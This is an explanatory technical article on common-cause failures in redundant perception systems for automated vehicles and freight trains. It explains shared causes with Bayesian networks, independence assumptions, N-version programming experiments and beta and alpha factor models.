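# Common-cause failures in learned perception: modelling correlated errors with shared parent nodes

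## What a common-cause failure is and how a Bayesian network shows one

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more components fail. The concept is from reliability engineering, where designers install spare components so that one can take over if another fails. A spare pump, for example, does not help if the same flood stops both pumps.

The same difficulty arises in self-driving vehicles. They rely on learned perception components, which are software trained on data to turn sensor signals into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian ahead". Cameras, radars and laser scanners (lidars) may each feed such software, and designers fit several so that one can report an object that another misses (a false negative). The value of the extra components depends on how often they miss the same object, which can be far more often than you would expect from their separate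 records.

Engineers do not all define common-cause failure the same way. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, counts these failures among the major contributors to the risk from nuclear power plants and states that no standard definition exists. Later definitions agree that the failures share a single cause. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) applies the term to failures of several items that result from a single cause and would otherwise be considered independent, and notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective. The car industry's reference standard, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), requires the failures to result directly from one event or root cause, which may be inside or outside the components.

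The word "directly" distinguishes a common-cause failure from a cascading failure, in which one component's failure causes the next. In a cascade, a program might misjudge where the lane runs, and a second program, which uses the lane to decide which objects matter, would therefore discard a pedestrian. Low sun that washes out the images of two cameras is a common cause, because neither camera's failure led to the other's. A barrier between components can stop a cascade, but it can't keep the sun from affecting both cameras. ISO also allows that a cascade may be the root of a common-cause failure, as when a power supply breaks and disables two cameras.

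A common-mode failure is one in which components fail in the same manner. ISO treats it as a special case of common-cause failure, whereas the IEC defines it only by the manner of failure and says that the causes may differ. If two cameras miss the same pedestrian, one because of a cracked lens and the other because of a programming error, that is a common-mode failure under the IEC's definition but not under ISO's.

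How components fail matters because many safety mechanisms compare outputs. ISO's example is a system with two temperature sensors that switches to a safe state when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift by a similar amount, the difference stays below the limit and the system continues with two wrong readings. The sensors' errors don't have to be identical to go undetected, whereas two processors must fail identically if a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle. Perception is closer to the temperature sensors. If one camera reports nothing and the other reports a lamp post, their outputs differ, but neither gives the vehicle a reason to brake for a pedestrian.

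### Redundancy, voting and fault trees

A channel is one complete path from sensor to decision. A redundant system has several channels and needs a rule for combining their outputs. If a car brakes whenever either of two channels reports an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both channels miss it, but a false alarm from either one makes it brake unnecessarily. If it brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but a miss by either channel is enough to cause a collision.

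Two-of-three voting is the usual compromise. The system acts when at least two of three channels agree, so that no single channel can cause either kind of error. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe such a scheme in their account of the safety case for BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. If the three channels miss an object with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and do so independently, the voter misses it with probability

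p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The first three terms are the probabilities that both channels in each pair miss the object. The last term is a correction, because cases where all three miss are included in every pair but should count only once. If each channel misses one object in a hundred, the result is about three in ten thousand.

Engineers usually set out calculations of this kind in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to basic events through AND and OR gates. H. A. Watson devised the method at Bell Laboratories in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the undesired event at the top, such as "car does not brake for pedestrian", and works down to its causes. An OR gate needs only one of its input events to occur, while an AND gate needs all of them. If the inputs to an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply,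 which is why the calculated failure probability of a redundant system is so small.

A fault tree can represent a shared cause if the analyst enters it as a basic event on several branches, but the calculation becomes harder because the branches are no longer independent. Gansch and Adee (2023) raise a more awkward problem in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They object that cause and effect in a fault tree are deterministic, meaning that when the basic events occur, so does the failure above them. Extensions with probabilities exist, but in their view these still cannot represent dependencies in general. A fault tree suits a flood that always stops a pump, but it is a poor fit for low sun, which makes a camera miss some pedestrians and not others.

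### Failure without a defect

A broken part deviates from its specification, and an engineer who finds the deviation can replace the part. A learned perception component can fail even when no part of it is defective. The chip works, the program runs as written, and the network correctly computes the function it learned in training, but that function gives the wrong result for some images.

A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case, in which a system is hazardous despite having none of the faults treated in the older standard. Its examples include a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly and an algorithm that is not robust to variations in sensor input, and it describes such factors as particularly relevant to machine learning. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the scene that sets off the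 hazardous behaviour, such as fog or an object half hidden behind a parked van.

ISO concedes that these weaknesses could be classed as systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they call for different measures. Werling and colleagues object that keeping two frameworks consistent creates extra work, and that the older standard's principle of resolving every identified error does not suit perception. Their example is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre along the road. Thorough enough testing will always find violations, and no state-of-the-art system can meet the requirement with probability 1. Under either classification, the safety calculation now needs the probability of a miss instead of a list of defects.

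Common-cause failures limit the protection that redundancy gives. An identical spare protects against random wear because the two parts seldom wear out in the same hour. But two copies of one trained network always produce the same wrong output when they receive the same image, so the second copy adds no protection. Designers can vary the network, its training data or the sensor, but failures still depend on the scene, which is the same for all of a car's channels.

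### Nodes, parents and tables

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities. An arrow from one node to another makes the first a parent of the second, and no path of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has a single list of probabilities.

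Gansch and Adee give an example with two nodes. The parent is the object in front of the camera, which is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with 0.3, and something the developers did not foresee with 0.1. The child is the output of the classifier, the software that assigns the object to a category. If the object is a pedestrian, the child's probability table assigns 0.9 to the output "pedestrian", 0.005 to "car" and 0.045 to no output. The remaining 0.05 is for cases where the analysts do not know how the classifier would perform. The probability of meeting a pedestrian and getting no output is therefore 0.3 × 0.045, or 1.35%.

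The general rule is that the probability of any complete combination of values is a product with one factor for each node:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ),

where the upright bar means "given". Probability theory alone permits a weaker statement, in which each factor depends on all the quantities that came before it in some order. A Bayesian network drops everything except the parents. This is an assumption of conditional independence: two quantities may be related overall and yet be unrelated once one knows the values of certain others. The substance of a network therefore lies as much in the arrows an analyst leaves out as in those drawn.

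Leaving out arrows also reduces the number of probabilities needed. Ten yes-or-no quantities have 1,024 possible combinations, and a full table needs a probability for each. If no node has more than three parents, the network needs at most 80 entries, eight for each node. This advantage disappears when many arrows point to one node, because each additional yes-or-no parent doubles the number of rows in that node's table. Gansch and Adee acknowledge this drawback for large systems, though they point to techniques that reduce the burden.

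### Two cameras and low sun

Take two camera classifiers, A and B, and one shared parent, glare. The figures are illustrative. Glare is present 2% of the time. In glare each classifier misses a pedestrian with probability 0.2, and otherwise with probability 0.001. There is no arrow between A and B, so once the presence or absence of glare is settled, their misses are independent. The factorisation is

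P(glare, A, B) = P(glare) × P(A | glare) × P(B | glare).

Tested alone, each of the two classifiers misses 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00498 of all pedestrians. If an engineer puts the two under an AND gate and multiplies their miss rates, the calculated probability that both miss is 0.00498², or about 2.5 in 100,000.

The network requires the multiplication to take place separately in each condition, before the results are added:

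| Condition | Probability of condition | Each classifier misses | Both miss, in this condition | Share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| No glare | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000098 |

The total probability that both cameras miss is about 8.0 in 10,000, roughly 32 times the figure from multiplying their separate miss rates. Almost all of it comes from the 2% of the time when the sun is low. The correlation coefficient between the two misses is only about 0.16, which would count as weak in most fields. When failures are rare, a weak correlation is enough to remove most of the benefit expected from the second camera.

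One can also reason backwards, from a miss to its cause. Suppose A has missed a pedestrian. A does this in 0.00498 of all encounters, and 0.004 of all encounters are misses by A in glare, so the probability of glare rises from 2% to about 80%. B's probability of a miss then rises from about 0.5% to 0.80 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.001, or about 16%. A's miss is evidence of glare, which B is also exposed to, but it does not itself affect B. If the engineer had already known there was glare, learning of A's miss would have left B's probability at 20%.

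The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this pattern in a book published in 1956, after his death, and said that the common cause "screens off" its effects from each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. If the food is tainted on one night in ten, and each actor's probability of illness is 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%. A correlation is therefore a reason to look for a shared cause, but it doesn't prove that the cause was present on a given night.

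Two further points in the entry apply to perception. First, two effects with two common causes remain correlated when only one of the causes is known. A network with a node for glare but none for, say, a gap in the classifiers' shared training data would therefore still understate how often both miss. Second, a cause that varies by degree does not in general screen off its effects from each other when the analyst records it only as "present" or "absent". Suppose that half of all glare is mild, with a miss probability of 0.05, and half is severe, with a miss probability of 0.35. The average miss probability in glare is still 0.2, and each classifier still misses 0.498% of pedestrians. But the probability that both miss the same pedestrian rises from 8.0 to 12.5 in 10,000, because two misses are far more likely in severe glare. A network that records glare only as present or absent would leave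 out this increase.

Let q be the probability of a miss in a given condition, the same for both classifiers. The probability that both miss is the average of q², which equals the square of the average of q plus the variance of q. All the results above follow from this identity. Multiplying the two classifiers' average miss probabilities leaves out the variance. In the glare example, the square contributes 0.000025 and the variance 0.000776. The misses would be independent only if q were the same in every condition.

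Research on conventional software reached the same conclusion four decades ago. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled systems that run several separately written versions of a program, using a function that describes how strongly faults tend to make the versions fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains their key idea, which is that a program's inputs vary in difficulty and that this alone prevents the versions from failing independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini accept that there is clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain over a single one, but they regard the assumption of independence as untenable and the actual degree of dependence as hard to assess. The same algebra applies to learned classifiers because it does not depend on how a program was produced.

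Voting does not remove the problem. With a third camera of the same kind and two-of-three voting, the system misses about 210 pedestrians in 100,000, compared with 7.4 if the cameras failed independently. Replacing the third camera with a radar that misses 0.498% of pedestrians, with or without glare, lowers the figure to 84 in 100,000. This is still about eleven times the independent figure, because the two cameras can fail together in glare and outvote a radar that detected the pedestrian.

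The figure of 8.0 in 10,000 was already implicit in the two tables. A shared parent exposes correlated errors only by making the analyst write down the condition behind them. An analyst who never thought of glare would have the same test records for A and B but would calculate 2.5 in 100,000.

Safety engineers can handle common-cause failures in three ways. They can treat the channels as independent if they differ enough, as Werling and colleagues do in a first analysis of camera, lidar and radar. They can represent all dependence with one number, such as the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures assumed to also affect its redundant partners. Or they can model each shared cause as a parent node in a Bayesian network, as Gansch and Adee recommend.

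The choice depends largely on facts that the glare example assumed. If learned components with different sensors or training hardly ever fail together more often than chance predicts, multiplying their failure probabilities is good enough and the other methods are unnecessary. If they do fail together more often than that, parent nodes help only to the extent that someone can identify the causes, while a single number also covers unidentified causes. Both methods also need probabilities, which are hard to estimate when joint failures are rare. In 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, the two cameras above would face glare about 200 times and both miss the pedestrian about eight times, and a system fit for the road would have to fail far less often.

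## The case for treating different channels as independent

The best reason for treating channels as independent is that nobody can otherwise demonstrate a very low failure rate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, sets a target of one at-fault accident per billion hours of driving. To confirm that rate by testing the whole car, engineers would have to record more than a billion hours. The average American driver spends less than 300 hours a year on the road, so this would take about 3.3 million cars a full year of typical driving, and the result would hold only for the software tested.

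If channels fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates instead of measuring the combined rate directly. It takes on the order of 10,000 trials to show that a channel misses one object in 10,000. If a second channel is as good and fails independently, the combined miss rate is the square of the single-channel rate, or one object in 100 million, and engineers can show this without running 100 million trials.

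### BMW's three sensors

In Werling and colleagues' framework for BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives by itself but can ask the driver to take over, engineers first list the situations in which the car could do harm and give each a share of a total risk that must stay below that of human drivers. They then design redundant channels, measure how often each one fails, simulate how the failures combine, and monitor the fleet after release. Werling and colleagues contrast this with the "approval trap", in which a company builds a car, treats it as a black box and tries to prove its safety by driving it.

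An example in the paper shows how strict the resulting requirements can be. The vehicle ahead steers round a car stopped between two lanes, and the automated car must react to the obstacle that appears. Suppose this happens once in 50 hours of driving, a failure to react always causes a collision, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the situation may cause at most one death in a billion hours, the car may fail in no more than 5 of every 10 million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, or about 100 million hours of driving.

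The paper's simplest example of the way out uses three sensors and two-of-three voting. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2),

which is the average that results if every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the test. The formula keeps a sensor that has not failed yet from receiving a failure probability of zero. The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. (A later example in the paper prints the same estimates ten times too small.) The voter fails when at least two sensors miss, so the main terms are

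(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1002² = 11 / 1,004,004,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. An engineer who tested the combined system as a black box would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to arrive at the same estimate. The assumption of independence has cut the test data by a factor of 100. The saving is larger for the stopped car: three equally good channels could meet that requirement if each missed one obstacle in about 2,450, and a few thousand trials per channel would replace the two million.

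The 1,000 encounters can't confirm that the sensors fail independently. If they do, two of them should miss the same encounter about once in 90,000, so the test will almost certainly contain no shared misses. But if shared misses were 20 times as common, the test would still have about an 80% chance of containing none.

The support for independence therefore has to come from the design. BMW's channels use different physical principles (camera, radar and lidar), and each has its own tracking software and safe-distance check. Developers train the neural networks on independent datasets collected on the road and check the shared training and evaluation tools for errors. The system in the paper's examples also does not operate in rain, which removes one condition that could affect several sensors. The engineers estimate miss rates separately for each hazardous situation. A stationary car may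 be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one, but this difference cannot make their misses correlate within tests that contain only stationary cars.

Werling and colleagues think that using different sensor principles can often minimise the influence of shared factors but cannot remove it entirely. They describe the channels as "(mostly) independent" and give a counterexample from their two non-camera sensors. Radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, so both may miss it.

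### Six camera channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, rely much more on multiplying failure probabilities. They design an obstacle detector for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. It may overlook an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), a limit they consider adequate because a freight train endangers fewer people than a passenger train.

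The basic unit is a module with two cameras. One camera feeds a neural network, and the other feeds an image-processing program that uses no machine learning. The module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The system has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track, so the system misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

To look for systematic blind spots in a channel, the authors propose dividing the images it recognises as obstacles into classes and drawing test images until every class has appeared, as in the coupon collector's problem. If a long enough series contains no obstacle outside the known classes, they would conclude with a stated confidence that the list of classes is complete. They have not run these tests. They take their miss rates from published reports, which suggest that both kinds of channel currently miss at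 least 2% of obstacles.

With a miss rate of 4% for each channel, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of obstacles. If an obstacle or a degraded image turns up twice a day, one module produces a dangerous miss about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour, more than a thousand times the limit. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its inputs.) Three independent modules bring the rate down to

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

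about 300 times below the limit. Six mediocre detectors have become one excellent detector, entirely through multiplication.

The authors defend the independence of the two channels in a module in stages. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no communication links between them. Fog, snow and sandstorms can still blind both cameras. The authors set these conditions aside because a camera can recognise its own blindness, for example when consecutive images are identical and contain no discernible shapes. They expect at least one channel to notice and stop the train. What remains is the possibility that the two programs evaluate images in a similar way, and for this they propose a statistical test:

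1. Run both channels on the same sequence of obstacle images.
2. For every image, use an explanation algorithm to find the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, and record them as a grid of ones and zeros.
3. Apply a chi-squared test, which compares how often combinations of values occur with how often they would occur if the two series of grids were unrelated.
4. If the test indicates dependence, retrain the network on different data or change its layers, and start again.
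5. If it does not, treat the misses as independent and multiply their probabilities.

Gleirscher and colleagues did not run this test. It could show that both programs rely on the same part of the picture, but it compares the grounds for their results, not their misses. The last step is valid only if a channel's pixel grid determines whether the channel misses the obstacle. Two programs might rely on different pixels and still both overlook a grey obstacle on grey ballast, because the contrast is low everywhere. The test might also reject two excellent detectors because both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, as they should.

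Counting joint misses would be more direct, and it is feasible for one module at these miss rates. In 10,000 obstacle images, two independent channels would both miss about 16, and an engineer would notice if they both missed 32. Counting is not possible for the whole system, because the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle only about 1.2 times in a million. A shared weakness that affected two obstacles in a million would exceed that limit, and a test with 10,000 images would almost certainly include no such obstacle. The proposed test also covers only the two channels within a module. The case for independence between the three modules rests on their different training and image-recognition software, although all six channels view the same track through cameras.

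How much independence an engineer needs depends on the safety target. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the safe.trAIn research project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. It also cites a finding that human drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. A single module from the freight-train study would meet the 1% target even if its channels missed obstacles together six times as often as chance predicts. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is fairly safe when the target is this modest, but it becomes hazardous when the calculated probability is many orders of magnitude below anything engineers have observed.

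### Independence up to a constant

The Mobileye researchers do not require complete independence. They define a weaker condition, which holds for two failures if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

With c = 1, joint failures are no more frequent than under independence, and a larger c allows more dependence. The proposed design has three subsystems, which different teams could engineer separately using different technologies, and takes a majority vote on whether the situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a dangerous situation with probability at most p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp², because each of the three pairs fails together with probability at most cp². The same bound applies to "ghosts", dangers that a subsystem reports where there are none. The probability that the majority makes either mistake is therefore at most 6cp².

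For a target of one in a billion and c = 1, each subsystem is allowed to err about once in 77,000 cases, hence the paper's figure of roughly 100,000 test examples. In the earlier example of two cameras and low sun, c is about 32, which raises the number of examples to about 440,000. Because this number grows only with the square root of c, the method still requires thousands of times less testing than a black-box trial even when there is considerable dependence between subsystems.

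Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that c should be small. Radar works well in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Camera and lidar both suffer in fog, rain and snow, but the camera is likely to miss objects while the lidar reports ghosts from particles in the air. They bound misses and ghosts separately, so a miss by one sensor and a ghost from the other do not count as a joint failure. The argument is harder to apply to the stationary object that both radar and lidar miss, because those errors are of the same type.

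*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a similar case for two complete sensing subsystems, each able to support driving by itself, and puts the probability that both fail at p². It distinguishes this from the usual design, in which software merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the world. The sensors in such a system overlap but are not independent, because its designers built it to rely on all of them.

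The 2017 paper assumes a value for c and does not measure one. It also treats c as a constant, although c can change as the sensors improve. Suppose that two channels miss objects only in one condition, which is present in a fraction f of encounters, and that each then misses with probability r. Each channel's overall miss probability is fr, and the probability that both miss is fr². Dividing fr² by (fr)² gives

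c = 1/f.

The rarer the condition, the larger c becomes. In the glare example, if engineers eliminated every miss outside glare, both cameras would improve, but c would rise from 32 to 50. If the remaining misses all occurred in a condition present in one encounter in 10,000, c would be 10,000. Developers usually fix frequent errors first, so the remaining errors are probably concentrated in unusual scenes.

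At the extreme, two channels always fail together, c equals 1/p, and the second channel adds nothing. For subsystems that err once in 100,000 cases, c could therefore be as high as 100,000. To confirm by testing that c is no greater than 32 in a system that meets Mobileye's target, engineers would have to show that a given pair fails together no more than once in about six billion cases. Multiplying the channels' error rates saves a vast amount of testing, but it relies on a value of c that only testing on that scale could establish.

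Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify independence at extremely low failure rates, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. The physical argument for different sensors still has some force, but it does not give a value for c.

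### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Butler and Finelli were writing about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter adopts the majority's answer. Proponents hoped that teams working separately would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program written by students at two universities. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every version on one million random inputs and compared its output with that of a reference program. Every version was correct on more than 99% of inputs, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten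 times as many as independence would predict.

Advocates of N-version programming objected that the experiment was small and that the students had worked without the strict development rules the method requires. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misstating what they had done. They had confined their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", and they had tested whether failures are independent, not whether extra versions are useful. The critics were right that one small program cannot establish how often versions fail together in general, but it is enough to refute the idea that separate development guarantees independence.

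A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), found that a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometric calculations, accounted for most of the joint failures.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later with AI systems in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 initial tests. On a million inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Geometry was again the main difficulty. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes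 smaller.

Majority voting still helped. A single version failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of all possible groups never failed, although 27 of the 48 single versions never failed either. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the method is useful, and a reduction of two thirds is worth having. But if the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once, so an engineer who multiplied the failure rates would have underestimated the group's failures by a factor of more than a hundred.

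### Why separate work produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model explains how programmers who never communicate can still write versions that fail together. In the model, a version is picked at random from all those that programmers might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x is θ(x), the probability that this version fails on x. The average of θ(x) over all inputs is p, the failure probability of a typical version.

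Two teams that work separately correspond to two independent picks, so both versions fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives the same identity as for the two cameras in glare:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ).

Independent development makes the channels' failures independent on each particular input, but a safety calculation needs the probability of joint failure across all inputs. Unless every input is equally difficult, that probability is higher than p², no matter how carefully a manager keeps the teams apart.

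Dividing by p² gives the constant from the Mobileye argument:

c = 1 + Var(θ)/p².

It depends on how unevenly difficulty is distributed. If a program rarely fails and nearly all its failures come from a few hard inputs, the variance is large compared with p², and so is c.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, dropped this assumption. If two teams use different development methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

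P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be zero or negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would, so assuming independence is pessimistic.

This is the best theoretical support for combining different sensors. The camera in the glare example misses 20% of pedestrians in glare, which affects 2% of encounters, and 0.1% otherwise. A radar paired with it might miss 20% of pedestrians near large metal objects, also 2% of encounters, and 0.1% elsewhere. If glare and metal objects coincide only by chance, the misses are independent, and both sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 2.5 of every 100,000 encounters. If glare and metal objects never coincide, the figure falls to 0.9,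 just over a third of the figure for independent misses.

A small overlap in the sensors' weaknesses is enough to reverse this. Suppose that one pedestrian in 1,000 is mostly hidden behind a parked van, and that each sensor misses 20% of these. Both sensors now miss the same pedestrian about 4.9 times in 100,000, while multiplying their miss rates gives 2.7. The hidden pedestrians barely change either sensor's miss rate but account for four fifths of the joint misses. A designer who chooses sensors with opposite weaknesses in sun and metal has good reason to expect low covariance from those two conditions, but the total covariance also includes conditions that are hard for both sensors.

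Using a different method does not always change which inputs are difficult. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which both had failed at least once. When the same agent system had written both programs, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. When different systems had written them, 87 of 158 pairs (55%) did, which is a modest improvement. Camera and radar differ much more than two coding agents do, but two neural networks that read similar images may not, so the covariance of their errors has to be measured.

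### A planner that assumes independent features

*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) shows a setting in which assuming independence does limited damage. Its planner is for agents such as a robot that puts away groceries. The robot sends its camera image to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and gets a probability for each fact it needs, such as whether the top shelf is clear. It multiplies these probabilities to estimate the probability of a complete state of the kitchen. Azran and Keren acknowledge that the facts are probably not independent, but modelling all their dependencies would often be intractable.

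The planner then excludes impossible states, such as those with the milk in two places. It collects the most probable of the remaining states until their total probability reaches a threshold, for example 90%, and looks for a plan that works in all of them.

The experiment measured the effect of assuming independence by adding a hidden nuisance event that, like a change in lighting, corrupted several answers at once. The event's probability ranged from zero to one half. When it occurred, it reversed the probabilities of a group of facts, so that 0.9 became 0.1. The facts were independent given whether the event occurred, but not otherwise, as with a shared parent node. The planner received the correct average probability for each fact but no information about the event, so any error in its estimates came from assuming independence.

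Across three types of task, the probability that the planner assigned to its set of states differed from the true value by at most 4.4 percentage points on average. The sets did grow, to as many as 4.6 times the necessary number of states. They contained the actual state in 84% to 98% of cases, while a planner that trusted the single most probable state was right in as few as 3.8%. The worst result came from the version of the test that the authors compare to shared lighting, in which the event affects the facts the model is least sure about. In one setting, only 27% of the sets actually reached the 90% threshold, although the average error there was 3.8 points.

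These disturbances are synthetic, and the authors do not claim that real vision-language models err this way. The planner copes with them because it can keep more possibilities open when it is uncertain, whereas a voter in a car has to decide whether to brake. The probabilities also differ in scale. An error of 4.4 percentage points does little harm to a planner that aims for 90%, but it is 4,000 times the failure probability that Werling and colleagues calculate for their three sensors.

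## The case for summing up dependence in one number

Nobody can list every cause that might stop two pumps in a nuclear power plant at once. Since the 1970s, nuclear safety analysts have therefore allowed for shared causes without identifying them. They assume that a certain fraction of failures will affect redundant components together, estimate that fraction from experience, and include it in the calculation.

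The simplest version has a single parameter, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures that also strikes all its redundant partners. Suppose that each of three channels misses an object with probability p. The analyst splits p into two parts. Causes that make all three channels miss at once account for βp, and causes that affect only one channel account for the remaining (1 − β)p. Under two-of-three voting, the system misses the object if a shared cause occurs or if two channels happen to miss it separately. There are three pairs of channels, so for small p the probability is approximately

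3((1 − β)p)² + βp.

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the first term is 2.7 in a million and the second is 50 in a million. The total is about 53 in a million, compared with 3 in a million under independence. Shared causes account for 5% of each channel's misses but about 95% of the system's misses.

A fixed β limits what redundancy can achieve. Three channels with β = 0.05 can be at most 20 times as reliable as one, and a fourth or fifth channel would add almost nothing. Better channels still help, but halving p only halves the system's misses, whereas under independence it would cut them to a quarter. Mobileye's bound implies the faster improvement because it caps the probability that two channels fail together at c times p² and holds c constant. If β is constant instead, c is roughly β/p, which is about 50 in this example and would be 5,000 if each channel missed only one object in 100,000.

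The choice matters most for systems with many channels. The freight-train detector of Gleirscher and colleagues has six camera channels, each of which misses 4% of obstacles. If the channels fail independently, the detector is within its safety limit by a factor of 300. With β = 0.05, all six would miss at least 0.2% of obstacles together, and the detector would exceed the limit by a factor of about 1,700. To meet the limit, β could be no higher than 0.00003, which means that only about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses could be shared.

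### Causes that strike some channels and not others

The beta factor assumes that a shared cause always strikes every channel. The alpha-factor model drops this assumption. As Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, it has a separate parameter for each possible number of failed components:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ).

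Here m is the number of redundant components, and nₖ is the number of failure events in which one cause made exactly k of them fail.

Suppose three channels encounter the same 100,000 objects and each miss 100. Of the 300 misses, 270 affect one channel alone. Twelve shared causes each make two channels miss the same object, and two more make all three miss. That gives 284 events, so α₂ is 12/284, or about 0.042, and α₃ is 2/284, or about 0.007. Leaving aside chance coincidences, a two-of-three voter fails 14 times.

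Because 30 of the 300 misses had shared causes, an analyst using the beta factor would set β to 0.1. The formula would then predict ten shared failures, each involving all three channels. That number is somewhat too low for the voter and five times too high for a system that fails only when all three channels miss.

The binomial failure rate model offers an explanation of how such a pattern might arise. It assumes that shocks hit the whole system at random, and that each channel then fails with the same probability r, independently of the others. The 12 double and two triple misses fit 54 shocks with r = 1/3, because

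54 × 3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) = 12 and 54 × (1/3)³ = 2.

The same shocks would also cause 24 single misses, which look like independent failures in the records, and 16 shocks would not appear in the records.

Low sun in the glare example is a shock of this kind, with r = 0.2. But the binomial model does not specify what the shock is, so an analyst has to infer its frequency and strength from the failure counts and cannot look up how often it will occur on another road.

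### Plant records and checklists

Joint failures are too rare at any one nuclear plant to give a reliable estimate. The Idaho National Laboratory therefore keeps a database of common-cause failures at all US plants for the country's nuclear regulator. Analysts pool these records into a starting estimate, then update it with data for a particular type of component. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) cites a pooled α₂ of 0.0205 for a group of two components, which means that about one failure event in 50 affects both.

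Estimates for some types of component are far from this average. According to Ma and colleagues, the starting estimates for pumps and generators are 40–70% below the pooled figure, while those for strainers, which keep debris out of the water supply, are two to three times higher. There are also fewer new events to estimate from. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and just two of those 13 were complete failures. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become increasingly difficult and suggest that a new method may be necessary.

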